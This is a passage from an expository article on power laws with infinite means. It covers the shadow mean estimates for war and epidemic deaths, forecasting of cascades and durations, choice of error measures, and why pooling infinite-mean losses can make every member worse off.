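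The natural cut-off is the typical largest of n draws, n^(1/(α − 1)) x_min, which grows with n. In a network of a million nodes whose degrees follow a power law with a minimum of one link, it is about 285,000 links at α = 2.1, well below the hard bound set by the number of other nodes. At α = 1.9 it is 4.6 million, which exceeds that bound. As such a network grows, the bound therefore takes effect only when α is below 2. The average degree then rises with the size of the network, and the infinite mean describes that rise.

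The two limits also determine when a sample can reveal a bound. The natural cut-off reaches b when

n = (b/x_min)^(α − 1)

Let n be the number of draws in which the unbounded law would produce, on average, one value above the bound. With far fewer than n draws, a sample from the bounded law is almost always indistinguishable from a sample from the unbounded one, and its average grows in the same way. With many more than n, the average levels off at the bounded mean. For α = 1.9 and a bound of 10^9 x_min, n is about 126 million. For Clauset's wars and a bound of 8 billion deaths, n is about 1,600 wars of at least 7,061 deaths, which would take about 5,700 years at the rate since 1823.

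### The shadow mean

Cirillo and Taleb proposed a way to estimate the mean of a quantity that has a remote upper bound but whose data look as if they came from an infinite-mean law. They call the result the shadow mean, because the data don't show it directly. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a lower threshold L and an upper bound H. For deaths, H is the world's population.
2. Replace each observation Y by Z = L − H ln((H − Y)/(H − L)). This hardly changes small values but stretches those near H without limit. With H at 7.2 billion, 10 million deaths become 10.007 million, 3.6 billion become 5 billion and 7 billion become 26 billion.
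3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the values of Z above L. Since Z has no upper bound, the fit can have an infinite mean without contradiction. It has two parameters, a scale σ and the extreme value index ξ, which is 1/(α − 1).
4. Convert the fitted distribution back to the original scale and calculate its mean, which is finite because Y can't exceed H.

The last step has an exact formula:

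shadow mean = L + (H − L) e^c c^(α − 1) Γ(2 − α, c), with c = (α − 1)σ/H

Γ(s, c) is the upper incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(s − 1) e^(−t) from c to infinity. When H is much larger than σ and α is below 2, the result grows as H^(2 − α), just as the truncated mean does. The result therefore still depends on the bound, but the method uses a stated bound in place of an unstated one, the largest event on record.

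| | War deaths | Epidemic deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 565 conflicts, years 1 to 2015 | 72 epidemics, 429 BC to 2020 |
| Smallest event included | 3,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
| Upper bound H | 7.2 billion | 7.7 billion |
| Threshold L | 145,000 | 200,000 |
| ξ (standard error) | 1.59 (0.13) | 1.62 (0.52) |
| α | 1.63 | 1.62 |
| Sample mean above L | 17.7 million | 13.9 million |
| Published shadow mean | 36.9 million | 20.1 million |

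### War deaths

The war data include civilian deaths, and Cirillo and Taleb rescaled each toll to the population of 2015. China's Three Kingdoms wars (184–280), which killed an estimated 38 million of the roughly 202 million people then alive, count as 1.35 billion deaths. No other conflict killed a larger share of humanity. The shadow mean above the threshold is about twice the sample mean, although putting the published parameters into the formula gives about 31 million, not 36.9 million.

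To test the effect of unreliable records, Cirillo and Taleb randomly dropped up to a tenth of the large conflicts, 100,000 times. In more than 99% of these trials ξ stayed above 1, where the mean appears infinite. The bound H has a moderate effect on the shadow mean. Raising H from 7.2 to 9 billion, a 25% increase, raises the shadow mean by 9%, to 40.4 million. But the whole population is not the only reasonable bound. A quarter of the population would still be above the record death toll of 19%, and using it would lower the shadow mean by roughly 40%.

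The logarithm in step 2 is also a choice, and it determines how the tail bends near H, where there are no data. The mean is about 21 million if the fitted law stops at 7.2 billion, and about 34 million if every larger draw counts as exactly 7.2 billion. Such differences are small near α = 2, but at α = 1.63 they are comparable to the gap between the sample mean and the shadow mean.

The data are uncertain too, especially for some of the largest events. Estimates of all deaths in the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China range from 10 to 70 million (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019, *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*), while the Correlates of War data set, which Clauset used, lists about 111,000 battle deaths for one phase of it. Cirillo and Taleb warn that historians' labels, such as the Mongol invasions, can also combine many separate wars into one enormous event,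 and the Three Kingdoms entry covers 96 years.

Clauset objects to rescaling by population because this assumes that wars grow in proportion to the number of people in the world. He sees little evidence for that assumption, and because population has grown so much, rescaling nearly always makes violence appear to decline.

### Have wars changed?

A single mean for two thousand years of wars has a clear meaning only if the wars come from one distribution. Many scholars believe they don't, and that a "long peace" began after the Second World War.

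Clauset tested this against a model in which the distribution of war sizes doesn't change over time. The model keeps the starting years of the 95 interstate wars in the data and gives each war a size drawn at random from the historical ones. He counted the top quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939 and only five from 1940 to 2003. But 62% of the simulations had a period of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so the long peace is not unusual under the model. It would have to continue at the same rate for about another century to become statistically distinguishable from chance. Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion from waiting times. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths were 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied by more than that, so six decades without one is weak evidence of change.

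A test can fail to detect a change that did occur, and other methods do find one. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the whole distribution of battle deaths in the same 95 wars, not only its tail, and identified 1950 as the most likely date of a change. Fagan and colleagues searched for any number of changes and found them around 1910 and 1950, whether or not they adjusted for population, with others around the 1830s and 1994.

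Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel criticise the data in *After the Hemoclysm*. The list of interstate wars includes nineteenth-century wars only if they were between states that Britain or France recognised. This leaves out most colonial wars and makes the century look more peaceful than it was. They used a newer list, Project Mars, which has 252 conventional wars since 1800. About 1.34 wars began each year from 1800 to 1950, a rate that would have predicted 82 for 1951 to 2011. There were 49, and the probability of so few at the earlier rate is below 0.0001. They set Cirillo and Taleb's analysis aside because its data are not public.

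Their evidence weakens as wars get larger. For wars above the median size of 4,178 killed, the probability is about 0.03, and for the largest quarter they found no good evidence of a decline. They point out that so few wars could hardly reveal a decline. Even at the median, their test would detect a 30% slowdown less than half the time. With α near 1.5, nearly all of the mean comes from the largest wars, where the evidence is weakest. A fall in the number of wars would also leave the mean deaths per war unchanged, although it would reduce the deaths per century.

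### Epidemic deaths

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the same method to epidemics. The average death toll was 4.9 million and the median 76,000. Only 25 of the 72 epidemics killed more than 200,000 people, which is why the standard error of ξ is so large. If ξ were two standard errors below the estimate, it would be 0.58, and the mean would be finite even without a bound. Cirillo and Taleb accept that more data might point to a finite mean, but argue that the variance would still be infinite and the sample mean still unreliable.

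The published shadow mean for epidemics, 20.1 million deaths, is too low. The formula gives that figure only if the scale is reduced from 1.17 million to 0.21 million, which makes the curve describe all 72 epidemics. But Cirillo and Taleb compare the result with the sample mean of the 25 largest, then combine it with the smaller epidemics to get an overall mean of 7 million. With the scale they fitted to the 25, the shadow mean above the threshold is about 57 million, four times the sample mean, and the overall mean is about 20 million. The bound of 7.7 billion is also questionable, because the tolls are not rescaled for population growth. The Black Death killed 137.5 million people when the world population was 392 million.

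Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disputes the power law itself. A lognormal distribution fits all 72 epidemics well, with a p-value of 0.95. The fitted power-law exponent rises with the lower cut-off, as it would for lognormal data. Simulated lognormal samples also reproduce the plots that Cirillo and Taleb took as signs of an infinite mean. The lognormal fits significantly better than the power law except when the data are limited to the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths.

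Corral's alternative, a lognormal, has a finite mean. With his parameters it is about 25 million deaths, five times the recorded average of 4.9 million, and more than half of it comes from epidemics that would kill more people than exist. Cutting the lognormal off at 7.7 billion deaths lowers its mean to about 11 million. A finite-mean model can therefore need an upper bound as much as an infinite-mean one does. Under both models, the recorded average is probably too low.

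Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, tried to avoid the bound by measuring intensity, defined as deaths per year as a share of world population. In principle, a short enough epidemic can have any intensity. For epidemics between 1600 and 1945, they found a tail exponent of 0.71, or α = 1.71. Using intensity helps with the fitting, but the bound applies again when intensity is converted back into deaths, because an epidemic that lasts a year can't kill more than the whole population.

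### When is an infinite-mean model the better description?

Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models because these models often fit the observed losses better. They report the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's argument that the finite average of every sample is no reason to reject an infinite-mean model, because sample averages need not settle down as data accumulate. An infinite-mean law describes that behaviour. A bounded law with the same exponent describes it equally well until the data approach the bound, but the bound is an extra parameter that can't be estimated from the data. Chen and Wang warn that adding bounds or thinner tails can produce "varying or even misleading results", and the estimates of 21, 31 and 34 million for the same war data are an example.

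An infinite-mean model can't be defended when the cut-off lies within the range of the data, as it does for the AT&T telephone calls, because a model with a cut-off is more accurate there.

It also fails when the question is about sizes that can't occur. If Clauset's fit is extended without limit, about one in 1,600 large wars would have more battle deaths than there are people alive. Those impossible wars make the mean infinite, so the infinite value can't be used as an estimate of deaths.

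A known bound should go into the model. If an insurance policy pays at most 1,000 x_min and losses follow a power law with α = 1.9, the mean payout is 11 x_min, and ten thousand claims would be enough to estimate it to within about 5%. For wars and epidemics, nobody knows where the tail ends, so an estimate of the mean is only informative when stated with the bound it assumes.

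## What does a divergent mean do to forecasts?

A forecast for something that is still growing usually starts from the size it has already reached. If final sizes follow a power law, that size is enough to derive a forecast. Suppose a video has x views, and x is above the lower cut-off. The chance that it ends with more than y views is the tail probability at y divided by the tail probability at x:

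P(X > y, given X > x) = (y/x)^(−(α − 1))

This is the original power law with x in place of x_min, so the formulas for the median and mean carry over:

median final size = 2^(1/(α − 1)) x

mean final size = ((α − 1)/(α − 2)) x, for α > 2

| α | Chance of doubling | Median final size | 90th percentile | Mean final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 57% | 2.38x | 17.8x | infinite |
| 2 | 50% | 2x | 10x | infinite |
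| 2.1 | 47% | 1.88x | 8.1x | 11x |
| 2.5 | 35% | 1.59x | 4.6x | 3x |
| 3 | 25% | 1.41x | 3.2x | 2x |

At α = 2.1, the mean is above the 90th percentile, so a forecast of the mean will be too high 93% of the time and far too low in most of the remaining cases.

The forecast also rises as the item grows. At α = 2, a video with 1,000 views has a median final count of 2,000, and if it reaches 2,000 the median rises to 4,000. By contrast, men taller than 200 cm are on average only a few centimetres taller than that. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) describes the property behind this difference. In a fat-tailed distribution, the average of all values above a level K, divided by K, stays above 1 however large K becomes, whereas in a normal distribution this ratio approaches 1.

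An upper cut-off has much less effect on the median than on the mean. If α is 2, the median final size is 1.82x when the tail stops at 10x and 2x when it stops at 1,000,000x. The median is therefore a usable forecast even when the cut-off is unknown, provided the cut-off is not close to x.

### Will a post double?

The formula uses only the current size, but forecasters often know more, such as how fast a post is spreading. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) tested how much that knowledge helps with Facebook photo cascades, which form when users reshare a photo, their friends reshare it, and so on. They followed 150,572 public photos from June 2013, each with at least five reshares, for 28 days.

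When cascade sizes have such a heavy tail, a model trained to predict final size mostly fits the few largest cascades. Predicting whether a photo will reach some large fixed size has a different problem, because a model can be right most of the time by always answering no. Cheng and colleagues asked whether a cascade with k reshares would reach the median final size of all cascades that got that far. Half of them do by definition, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The fitted exponents were 2.1 for photos from pages (accounts of companies, celebrities and the like), 2.2 for photos from ordinary users and 2.1 overall. With α near 2, the median is about 2k, so they were in effect asking whether the cascade would double.

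The power-law fit for pages starts at 2,000 reshares, far above the sizes at which Cheng and colleagues made their predictions, so it doesn't strictly justify this step. But they checked the medians directly and found them to be about 2k in every task.

After a photo had been reshared five times, a logistic regression correctly predicted in 79.5% of cases whether it would reach ten reshares. The table gives the accuracy of the same method with different kinds of information.

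| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% |
| Timing of the first reshares | 78.0% |
| Who reshared | 73.0% |
| Everything except timing | 72.2% |
| Shape of the cascade | 67.1% |
| Who posted the photo | 63.7% |
| Content of the photo and caption | 55.8% |

Predictions improved as cascades grew, so it was easier to predict whether a photo would go from 25 reshares to 50 than from 5 to 10. Accuracy was above 80% for photos from pages and just under 70% for photos from users. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a similar result for Last.fm, Flickr, Goodreads and Twitter, where the speed of early spread accounted for almost all of the ability to predict popularity.

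Cheng and colleagues also found 983 groups of identical photos that different people had uploaded. Within a group, most copies got few reshares and one or a few got many. Given the early reshares of ten copies, their model picked the one that would end up with the most reshares 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Knowing whether a cascade will double is still of limited use. The photos in the first task averaged about 61 reshares, six times the median of ten. Under a pure power law with α = 2.1, the photos that double hold 93% of all reshares, and their final sizes have the same relative spread as those of the whole group. Perfectly predicting which photos double would therefore leave the total number of reshares almost as uncertain as before.

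### Predicting success before it starts

Predicting a film's total revenue after its opening weekend is different from predicting it from the script. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, call forecasting from early growth "peeking" and argue that only forecasts made before any growth has occurred can help someone create a success.

The best-known experiment on the second kind is the Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On its website, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants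 in the same world had downloaded each song.

Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, but the songs' shares of downloads differed more between worlds than between groups of people who chose independently. The differences grew when the site listed songs by popularity instead of in a random grid. The best songs, judged by the independent group's choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

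The unpredictability in this experiment comes from people copying one another, not from an infinite mean. A song's share of downloads can't exceed 1, and 48 songs are too few to reveal a tail. Copying can also create a power law if it continues for long enough, as in the models of growing networks. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports the same effect among AI agents. When agents chose independently, popularity was almost perfectly repeatable. In all 13 models, it became less repeatable when agents saw others' choices, and groups under strong influence followed early choices more than the options' own appeal.

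To look for the limit in real data, Martin and colleagues collected 852 million tweets with links from February 2015 and tried to predict how many retweets each would get, using only what was known when the user posted it. They measured accuracy by R², the fraction of the variance that a model explains. Features of the content alone gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2, and adding the user's past average of retweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with complete data. The past average alone did nearly as well as all features combined.

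To find out whether better data would help, they simulated billions of cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users whose follower counts had α = 2.05. When every item was equally infectious and the forecaster knew exactly how infectious, R² was about 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% between items, R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each item's exact value. They concluded that the realistic limit on prediction accuracy was probably not far from what they had achieved.

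R² is a poor measure for such data, however. It compares squared errors with the variance, which is infinite in a power law with α of 3 or less. If retweets had the exponent of 2.1 that Cheng and colleagues found for photos, the largest cascade would typically make up about half of the sum of all squared sizes, however large the sample. An R² of 0.48 would then largely reflect how well the model predicted a few enormous cascades. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that R² is sensitive to outliers and suggest that other measures might give different limits.

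### What newer prediction models achieve

Most recent models avoid this problem by predicting the logarithm of popularity. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction*, combine a post's text and images with facts about its author and the timing of its first reposts. Their model tracks a post for half an hour to three hours, then predicts how many more reposts it will get over the next one to three days. Its mean squared error, measured on base-2 logarithms as in training, was 1.24 to 1.29 on Twitter data and 2.23 to 2.75 on data from the Chinese site Weibo.

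An error of 1.24 means a forecast is typically off by a factor of about 2.2, and an error of 2.75 means a factor of about 3.2. Someone who knew only the current size of a large cascade, and that α was 2, would typically misjudge its further growth by a factor of about six. Early information therefore helps a great deal, but a simple model can get most of the benefit. A small neural network using only hand-made features was off by factors of about 2.3 and 3.9 on the same two tasks.

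Published accuracies may also be overstated. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Leakage to Fidelity*, point out that most researchers divide cascades at random into training and test sets, so a model can learn from events that happened after the ones it has to predict. When they trained on earlier periods and tested on later ones, the errors of seven models on citations of physics papers rose by 38% to 151%, and a different model ranked first. Some of the increase may come from a change in the task, because their time-ordered test also counts events within calendar periods instead of from each paper's publication.

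### Durations, Gott's rule and the Lindy effect

The conditional formula applies to durations too, with age in place of size. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a special case of it by a different route. In 1969 Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and assumed that the visit fell at a random moment in the Wall's lifetime. The fraction of the lifetime that had already passed was then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The total duration is more than y times the current age if that fraction is below 1/y, so

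P(total duration > y × age) = 1/y

Gott's argument gives a thing's total duration a power-law distribution with α = 2, so the median is twice its current age and the mean is infinite. There is a 50% chance that its future will last between a third of its age and three times its age. For the Berlin Wall, which was 8 years old when Gott applied the argument to it, that meant between 2 years and 8 months and 24 years. The Wall fell 20 years later, and Gott published the argument in 1993. This single success proves little, since a 50% interval should be right half the time.

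The main objection is that the rule is correct on average over all ages but can be wrong at any particular age. In a stable population, half of all people are in the first half of their lives, as the rule predicts. But a child of ten will almost certainly live to twice that age, and a person of 80 will not. The rule holds at every age only if lifetimes follow a power law with α = 2. Gott's assumption that the moment of observation is random also fails in many situations. Wedding guests, for example, see a marriage at its very start, so the rule would usually predict far too short a marriage.

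The Lindy effect is a broader claim about things that don't age, such as books and ideas. The longer they have lasted, the longer they should continue to last. A common version is that a book in print for 40 years should stay in print for another 40. For a power law, the mean remaining time is the current age divided by α − 2, so this version is true of the mean only at α = 3. It is true of the median only at α = 2, where the mean is infinite. At α = 2.1, the book's median remaining time is 35 years and the mean is 400.

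It may seem that the effect requires things to become sturdier with age. The philosopher Toby Ord showed in 2023 that it doesn't. Suppose every book has a constant yearly risk of going out of print, but the risk differs between books. The longer a book survives, the more likely it is to be one with a low risk, so its expected future gets longer even though the book itself hasn't changed. If the risks are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum c, the chance of surviving for more than t years is

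(1 − e^(−ct))/(ct)

For large t this is close to 1/(ct), a tail with α = 2. The power law holds only if some books have risks arbitrarily close to zero. If no book had a yearly risk below 1%, the tail would decline exponentially after a few centuries.

The retweet delays that Mathews and colleagues measured looked like a power law over the first three hours but not over 24, so a forecast based on the first three hours would overestimate how long people keep retweeting.

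### The dispute over epidemic forecasts

In 2020, two groups of researchers disagreed over whether to use single numbers to forecast epidemics, first on blogs and then in papers for the *International Journal of Forecasting*, which printed them in 2022. In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner blamed the failures on poor data, wrong assumptions, overly sensitive estimates, groupthink and selective reporting, among other causes. They thought some of these problems could be fixed and recommended modelling whole distributions of outcomes. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied that a single-number forecast would have been a mistake even if it had turned out right.

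According to *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), a summary on a forecasting institute's website, both men thought forecasting had failed. Ioannidis considered forecasts necessary but unreliable, and wanted better information before governments made decisions costing billions. Taleb objected to basing decisions on single numbers at all.

Taleb and colleagues base their argument on Cirillo and Taleb's earlier finding that deaths in past epidemics fit a power law with an infinite mean. They write that a quantity with α of 2 or less is "simply not forecastable", because there is no finite mean for the sample mean to converge to. They recommend treating anything with α up to 3.5 as unforecastable in practice, since its sample mean converges too slowly. That rule would include even scientific citations, whose exponent is about 3.2. The survey *Forecasting*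 (2020) repeats this advice, but Cirillo wrote that part of it, so it isn't independent support.

They also explain how a small error in an epidemic's growth rate can become a large error in its size. Let the size be X = e^r, where r is the growth rate multiplied by time. If r follows an exponential distribution with mean m, then

P(X > x) = x^(−1/m)

X follows a power law with α = 1 + 1/m, so its mean is infinite once m reaches 1. In their simulation, m was 2, which gives α = 1.5. A million draws made the average of r easy to estimate, but a single draw dominated the results for X. The infinite mean depends on r being exponential. If r were normal, X would be lognormal and have a finite mean. Taleb and colleagues show that a broad lognormal is also hard to forecast. In their example, 85% of outcomes are below the mean, and half are below 13% of it.

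The two sides draw opposite conclusions from uncertainty. Early in the pandemic, Ioannidis warned that governments were making decisions without reliable data. Taleb and colleagues answer that more observations of ordinary outcomes reveal little about extreme ones, and that waiting is dangerous when a threat multiplies. They compare the situation to that of a passenger who doubts the pilot and should leave while the plane is still on the ground. They add that a warning can be useful without being accurate, because people may act on it and prevent the outcome.

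Their case is strongest for the final death toll of a new epidemic and weaker for short-term forecasts. Planners in 2020 wanted to know how many hospital beds they would need in two weeks, which depends mostly on current cases and their growth. If a forecaster's typical error in the daily growth rate is two percentage points, the forecast of cases is off by a factor of about 1.3 after 14 days and about 7.4 after 100 days. The tail of the distribution of past death tolls has little bearing on the 14-day forecast but a lot on the 100-day one. Corral's objection, that a lognormal fits the historical death tolls better, weakens the claim that the mean is infinite, but not the claim that the final toll is very hard to predict.

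### Cost overruns in IT projects

Project budgets are a more routine kind of forecast. In 2011, Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported in *Harvard Business Review* that 1,471 IT projects had exceeded their budgets by 27% on average, but that one in six had an average overrun of 200%. If the other projects had come in on budget, the overall average would have been 33%, so they must have averaged about 8% under budget. Few projects had overruns near the 27% that a planner might have added as a precaution.

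In a larger 2022 study of 5,392 projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that the overruns follow a power law. They suggested that a problem in one component of a system can spread to the components that depend on it, and showed in a simulation that such chain reactions produce very large overruns. Chen and Wang cite the study as evidence that the tail of IT overruns can have an α of 2 or less.

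If the mean overrun diverges, the average overrun of past projects is a poor guide to the next one. By the conditional formula at α = 2, a project that is already far over budget has an even chance of at least doubling its overrun, and one chance in ten of multiplying it by ten or more. Organisations can impose an upper cut-off by cancelling projects, but its level depends on how much they are willing to lose.

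### Which error measures still work?

The best forecast depends on the measure of error. The usual measure, squared error, is smallest on average when the forecast is the mean. If α is 2 or less, there is no finite mean. If α is between 2 and 3, the mean is finite but the expected squared error of every forecast is infinite.

Two forecasts can sometimes be compared even when both have infinite expected errors. For an outcome X and two forecasts f and g, the difference in squared error is

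(X − f)² − (X − g)² = (g − f)(2X − f − g)

The difference between the squared errors of two forecasts, f and g, is linear in the outcome X, so its expected value is finite whenever α is above 2. The average difference still converges slowly, no faster than the average of X. The difference between their absolute errors can never exceed the distance between f and g, so comparing forecasts by absolute error works at any α.

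The table applies to an item that has reached size x and follows a power law with α above 1.

| Error measure | Best forecast | Expected error is finite | Expected difference between two forecasts is finite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | mean | if α > 3 | if α > 2 |
| Absolute error | median | if α > 2 | always |
| Quantile loss | the chosen quantile | if α > 2 | always |
| Percentage error | 2^(1/α) x | always | always |
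| Squared error of the logarithm | e^(1/(α − 1)) x | always | always |
| Brier score | chance of exceeding a level | always | always |

Quantile loss is an absolute error that penalises errors in one direction more heavily than in the other. Percentage error, the absolute error divided by the outcome, is always finite, but it favours low forecasts because a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. At α = 2, the best forecast by this measure is 1.41x, although the median is 2x.

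The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It can't exceed 1, so a single extreme outcome can't dominate it. However, errors in the probabilities of rare events barely change it. The chance that an outcome exceeds 1,000x is 0.2% at α = 1.9 and 0.05% at α = 2.1. Using the wrong one of these probabilities raises the expected Brier score by about two millionths, although the mean is infinite at α = 1.9 and 11x at α = 2.1.

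### What to forecast instead

The median is the simplest replacement for the mean, but it doesn't measure how far above it the upper half of the outcomes can go. Two quantities can have the same median even if one has a thin tail and the other has an infinite mean.

Quantiles describe more of the distribution. Financial regulators use one called value at risk, the loss a firm will exceed with a given small probability. They also use expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond that point. Chen and Wang point out that value at risk is always finite, while expected shortfall is infinite when the mean is. For a power law with α = 2.1, expected shortfall is 11 times value at risk at every level, so value at risk alone would give a bank little idea of its worst losses. A compromise is range value at risk, which averages the quantiles between two levels. At α = 2, the average between the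 90th and 99th percentiles is about 26 times the minimum loss, but this leaves out the worst 1% of outcomes, which make the mean infinite.

The probability that an event will exceed a given level is often easier to forecast than its size. Such forecasts are useful when a decision depends on a fixed threshold, such as whether a flood will rise above a dyke. Taleb and colleagues consider them useless for managing risk in general, since the damage depends on how far the outcome exceeds the threshold. They prefer to estimate the tail exponent, which is reasonably stable and can be extrapolated beyond the data. The extrapolation assumes that the power law continues beyond the largest observation, which the data can't confirm.

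The mean of the logarithm is also finite, and exponentiating it gives the typical multiple by which an item will grow. At α = 2.1, this is 2.5x. Models such as the one by Zhu and colleagues aim to forecast this typical growth, so they are better at describing typical posts than at predicting total traffic.

None of these summaries can be added up to forecast a total. For a thousand photos with 100 reshares each so far and α = 2.1, adding the median final sizes gives 188,000 reshares, and adding the forecasts based on logarithms gives about 250,000. The actual total will typically be about 600,000, and its expected value is 1.1 million. Someone who needs the total, such as an engineer planning server capacity, has to forecast its distribution directly, for example by simulating the thousand final sizes many times and reporting the median and 90th percentile of the sums.

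When α is below 2, the right forecast per item also depends on the number of items. At α = 1.8, and far from any upper cut-off, doubling the number of photos multiplies the typical total by 2.4, so a per-photo forecast that is right for a thousand photos is too low for two thousand.

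## Does pooling help when the mean is infinite, and what becomes of expected value?

Insurance adds up many people's losses and divides the total among them. When losses have a finite mean, each member's share gets closer to that mean as the pool grows, so an uncertain loss becomes a fairly predictable payment. When the mean is infinite, the average loss rises with the number of losses, and a bigger pool can leave every member worse off.

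### The tail of an average

Suppose n people with independent losses from the same power law agree to share them equally, so that each pays the average. The average exceeds a very high level x when the total exceeds nx. By far the likeliest way to reach such a total is for one loss to exceed nx by itself, and any of the n losses could be that one. Therefore

P(average > x) ≈ n P(X > nx) = n^(2 − α) P(X > x)

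Each member of a pool of n is exposed to n times as many disasters but pays only 1/n of each. At α = 2 these two effects cancel for very large losses. The table shows the chance that a member's share is extremely large, relative to the chance of an equally large loss for someone outside the pool.

| α | Pool of 10 | Pool of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
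| 2.1 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

Pooling helps at α = 2.1, where the mean is finite, but a pool of ten members reduces the chance of an extreme share by only about a fifth.

The formula is an approximation for very large x. For two members with α = 2 and x_min = 1, the exact result is

P(average > x) = 1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²)

The share has an 11.5% chance of exceeding 10, compared with 10% for a single loss, and a 1.03% chance of exceeding 100, compared with 1%. Pooling is therefore slightly harmful at α = 2, although the approximation predicts no effect.

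### Why the average is worse at every level

Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved the same for every pure power law with an infinite mean in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022). If α is 2 or less, a weighted average of independent losses exceeds any level above x_min more often than a single loss does, whatever the weights. Rustam Ibragimov had shown this in 2005 for one-sided stable laws with infinite mean, and others had proved it for power laws at very high loss levels.

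The theorem uses first-order stochastic dominance. A quantity Y dominates X in this sense if P(Y > x) is at least P(X > x) for every x. If X and Y are losses, anyone who prefers smaller losses should choose X, whatever their attitude to risk.

For two losses with α = 2, x_min = 1 and equal weights, the proof takes three steps:

1. If the second loss is at least 2x − 1, the average is at least x, because the first loss is at least 1. This has probability 1/(2x − 1).
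2. If the second loss is smaller than that, it is still at least 1, so the average reaches x whenever the first loss is at least 2x − 1.
3. Together these cases have probability (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)², which is greater than 1/x for every x above 1.

The argument also works with unequal weights and, by adding one loss at a time, with any number of losses. For exponents α below 2, raising each loss to the power 1/(α − 1) turns a power law with exponent 2 into one with exponent α. This power is greater than 1, so the function is convex. The average of the transformed losses is therefore at least as large as the transformed average, and the inequality still holds.

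If independent losses have a finite mean, their average cannot exceed every level at least as often as a single loss does and some levels more often. It would then have a larger mean than a single loss, but the two means are equal. This contradiction does not arise when the mean is infinite.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang also cover losses that occur only if a rare event happens, such as an earthquake, and losses with some kinds of negative dependence between them. If the quantities are gains instead, the conclusion reverses and everyone should want to share them.

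Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, extended the theorem to comparisons between two diversified portfolios. When α is 2 or less, a portfolio of independent power-law quantities tends to be larger the more evenly it is spread. An equal split is therefore best for an investor receiving such gains and worst for someone taking on such losses. Research funding may be an example of the first case, since Chen and Wang cite estimates of α below 2 for the returns on some technological innovations.

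### When does an infinite mean make pooling harmful?

Pooling can still reduce the chance of a large loss when the mean is infinite. Suppose the tail probability is 1/(x ln x) above x = e, so that the mean is infinite but α is exactly 2. For large x, the chance that the average of ten losses exceeds x is about ln x/ln(10x) times the chance that a single loss does. At x = 1,000,000, pooling reduces the chance by about 14%.

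Vincent (2026), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, gives a condition that this distribution fails. It compares paying a fraction θ of a loss with having a chance θ of paying all of it. The fraction is the worse option at every level if

θ P(X > x) ≤ P(X > x/θ), for every x

If this holds for all the relevant fractions, a diversified portfolio dominates putting everything into one randomly chosen risk. It holds for every θ when x P(X > x) never falls as x grows. For a power law, this product is proportional to x^(2 − α), which rises when α is below 2 and stays constant when α is 2. The product falls for the tail 1/(x ln x). *Stochastic dominance for linear combinations of infinite-mean risks* (2025) gives another general sufficient condition and, for one class of distributions, necessary conditions.

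The tail alone doesn't determine whether the average of several losses dominates a single loss, either. Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, show that two distributions can have the same far tail while dominance holds for only one of them, because their small and medium-sized losses differ. They also construct a process of accumulating losses in which the dominance fails over short periods but holds over all sufficiently long ones.

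Several recent papers relax the assumption that the risks are identical and independent. In *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity*, Chen, Lin and Wang (2026) prove that if independent power-law losses all have exponents of 2 or less, the value at risk of their total is larger than the sum of their separate values at risk at every probability level, even when the exponents differ. If the losses have finite means, the value at risk of the total can be at least as large as that sum at every level only when the losses are perfectly positively dependent, and then the two are equal.

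Disasters often hit many people at once. Miao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean*, model each loss as a common shock multiplied by an individual factor. They prove that sharing can't reduce the value at risk, whatever the individual factors, exactly when the shock is the product of a power-law variable with α = 2 and an independent positive variable. Pure power-law shocks with exponents below 2 meet this condition.

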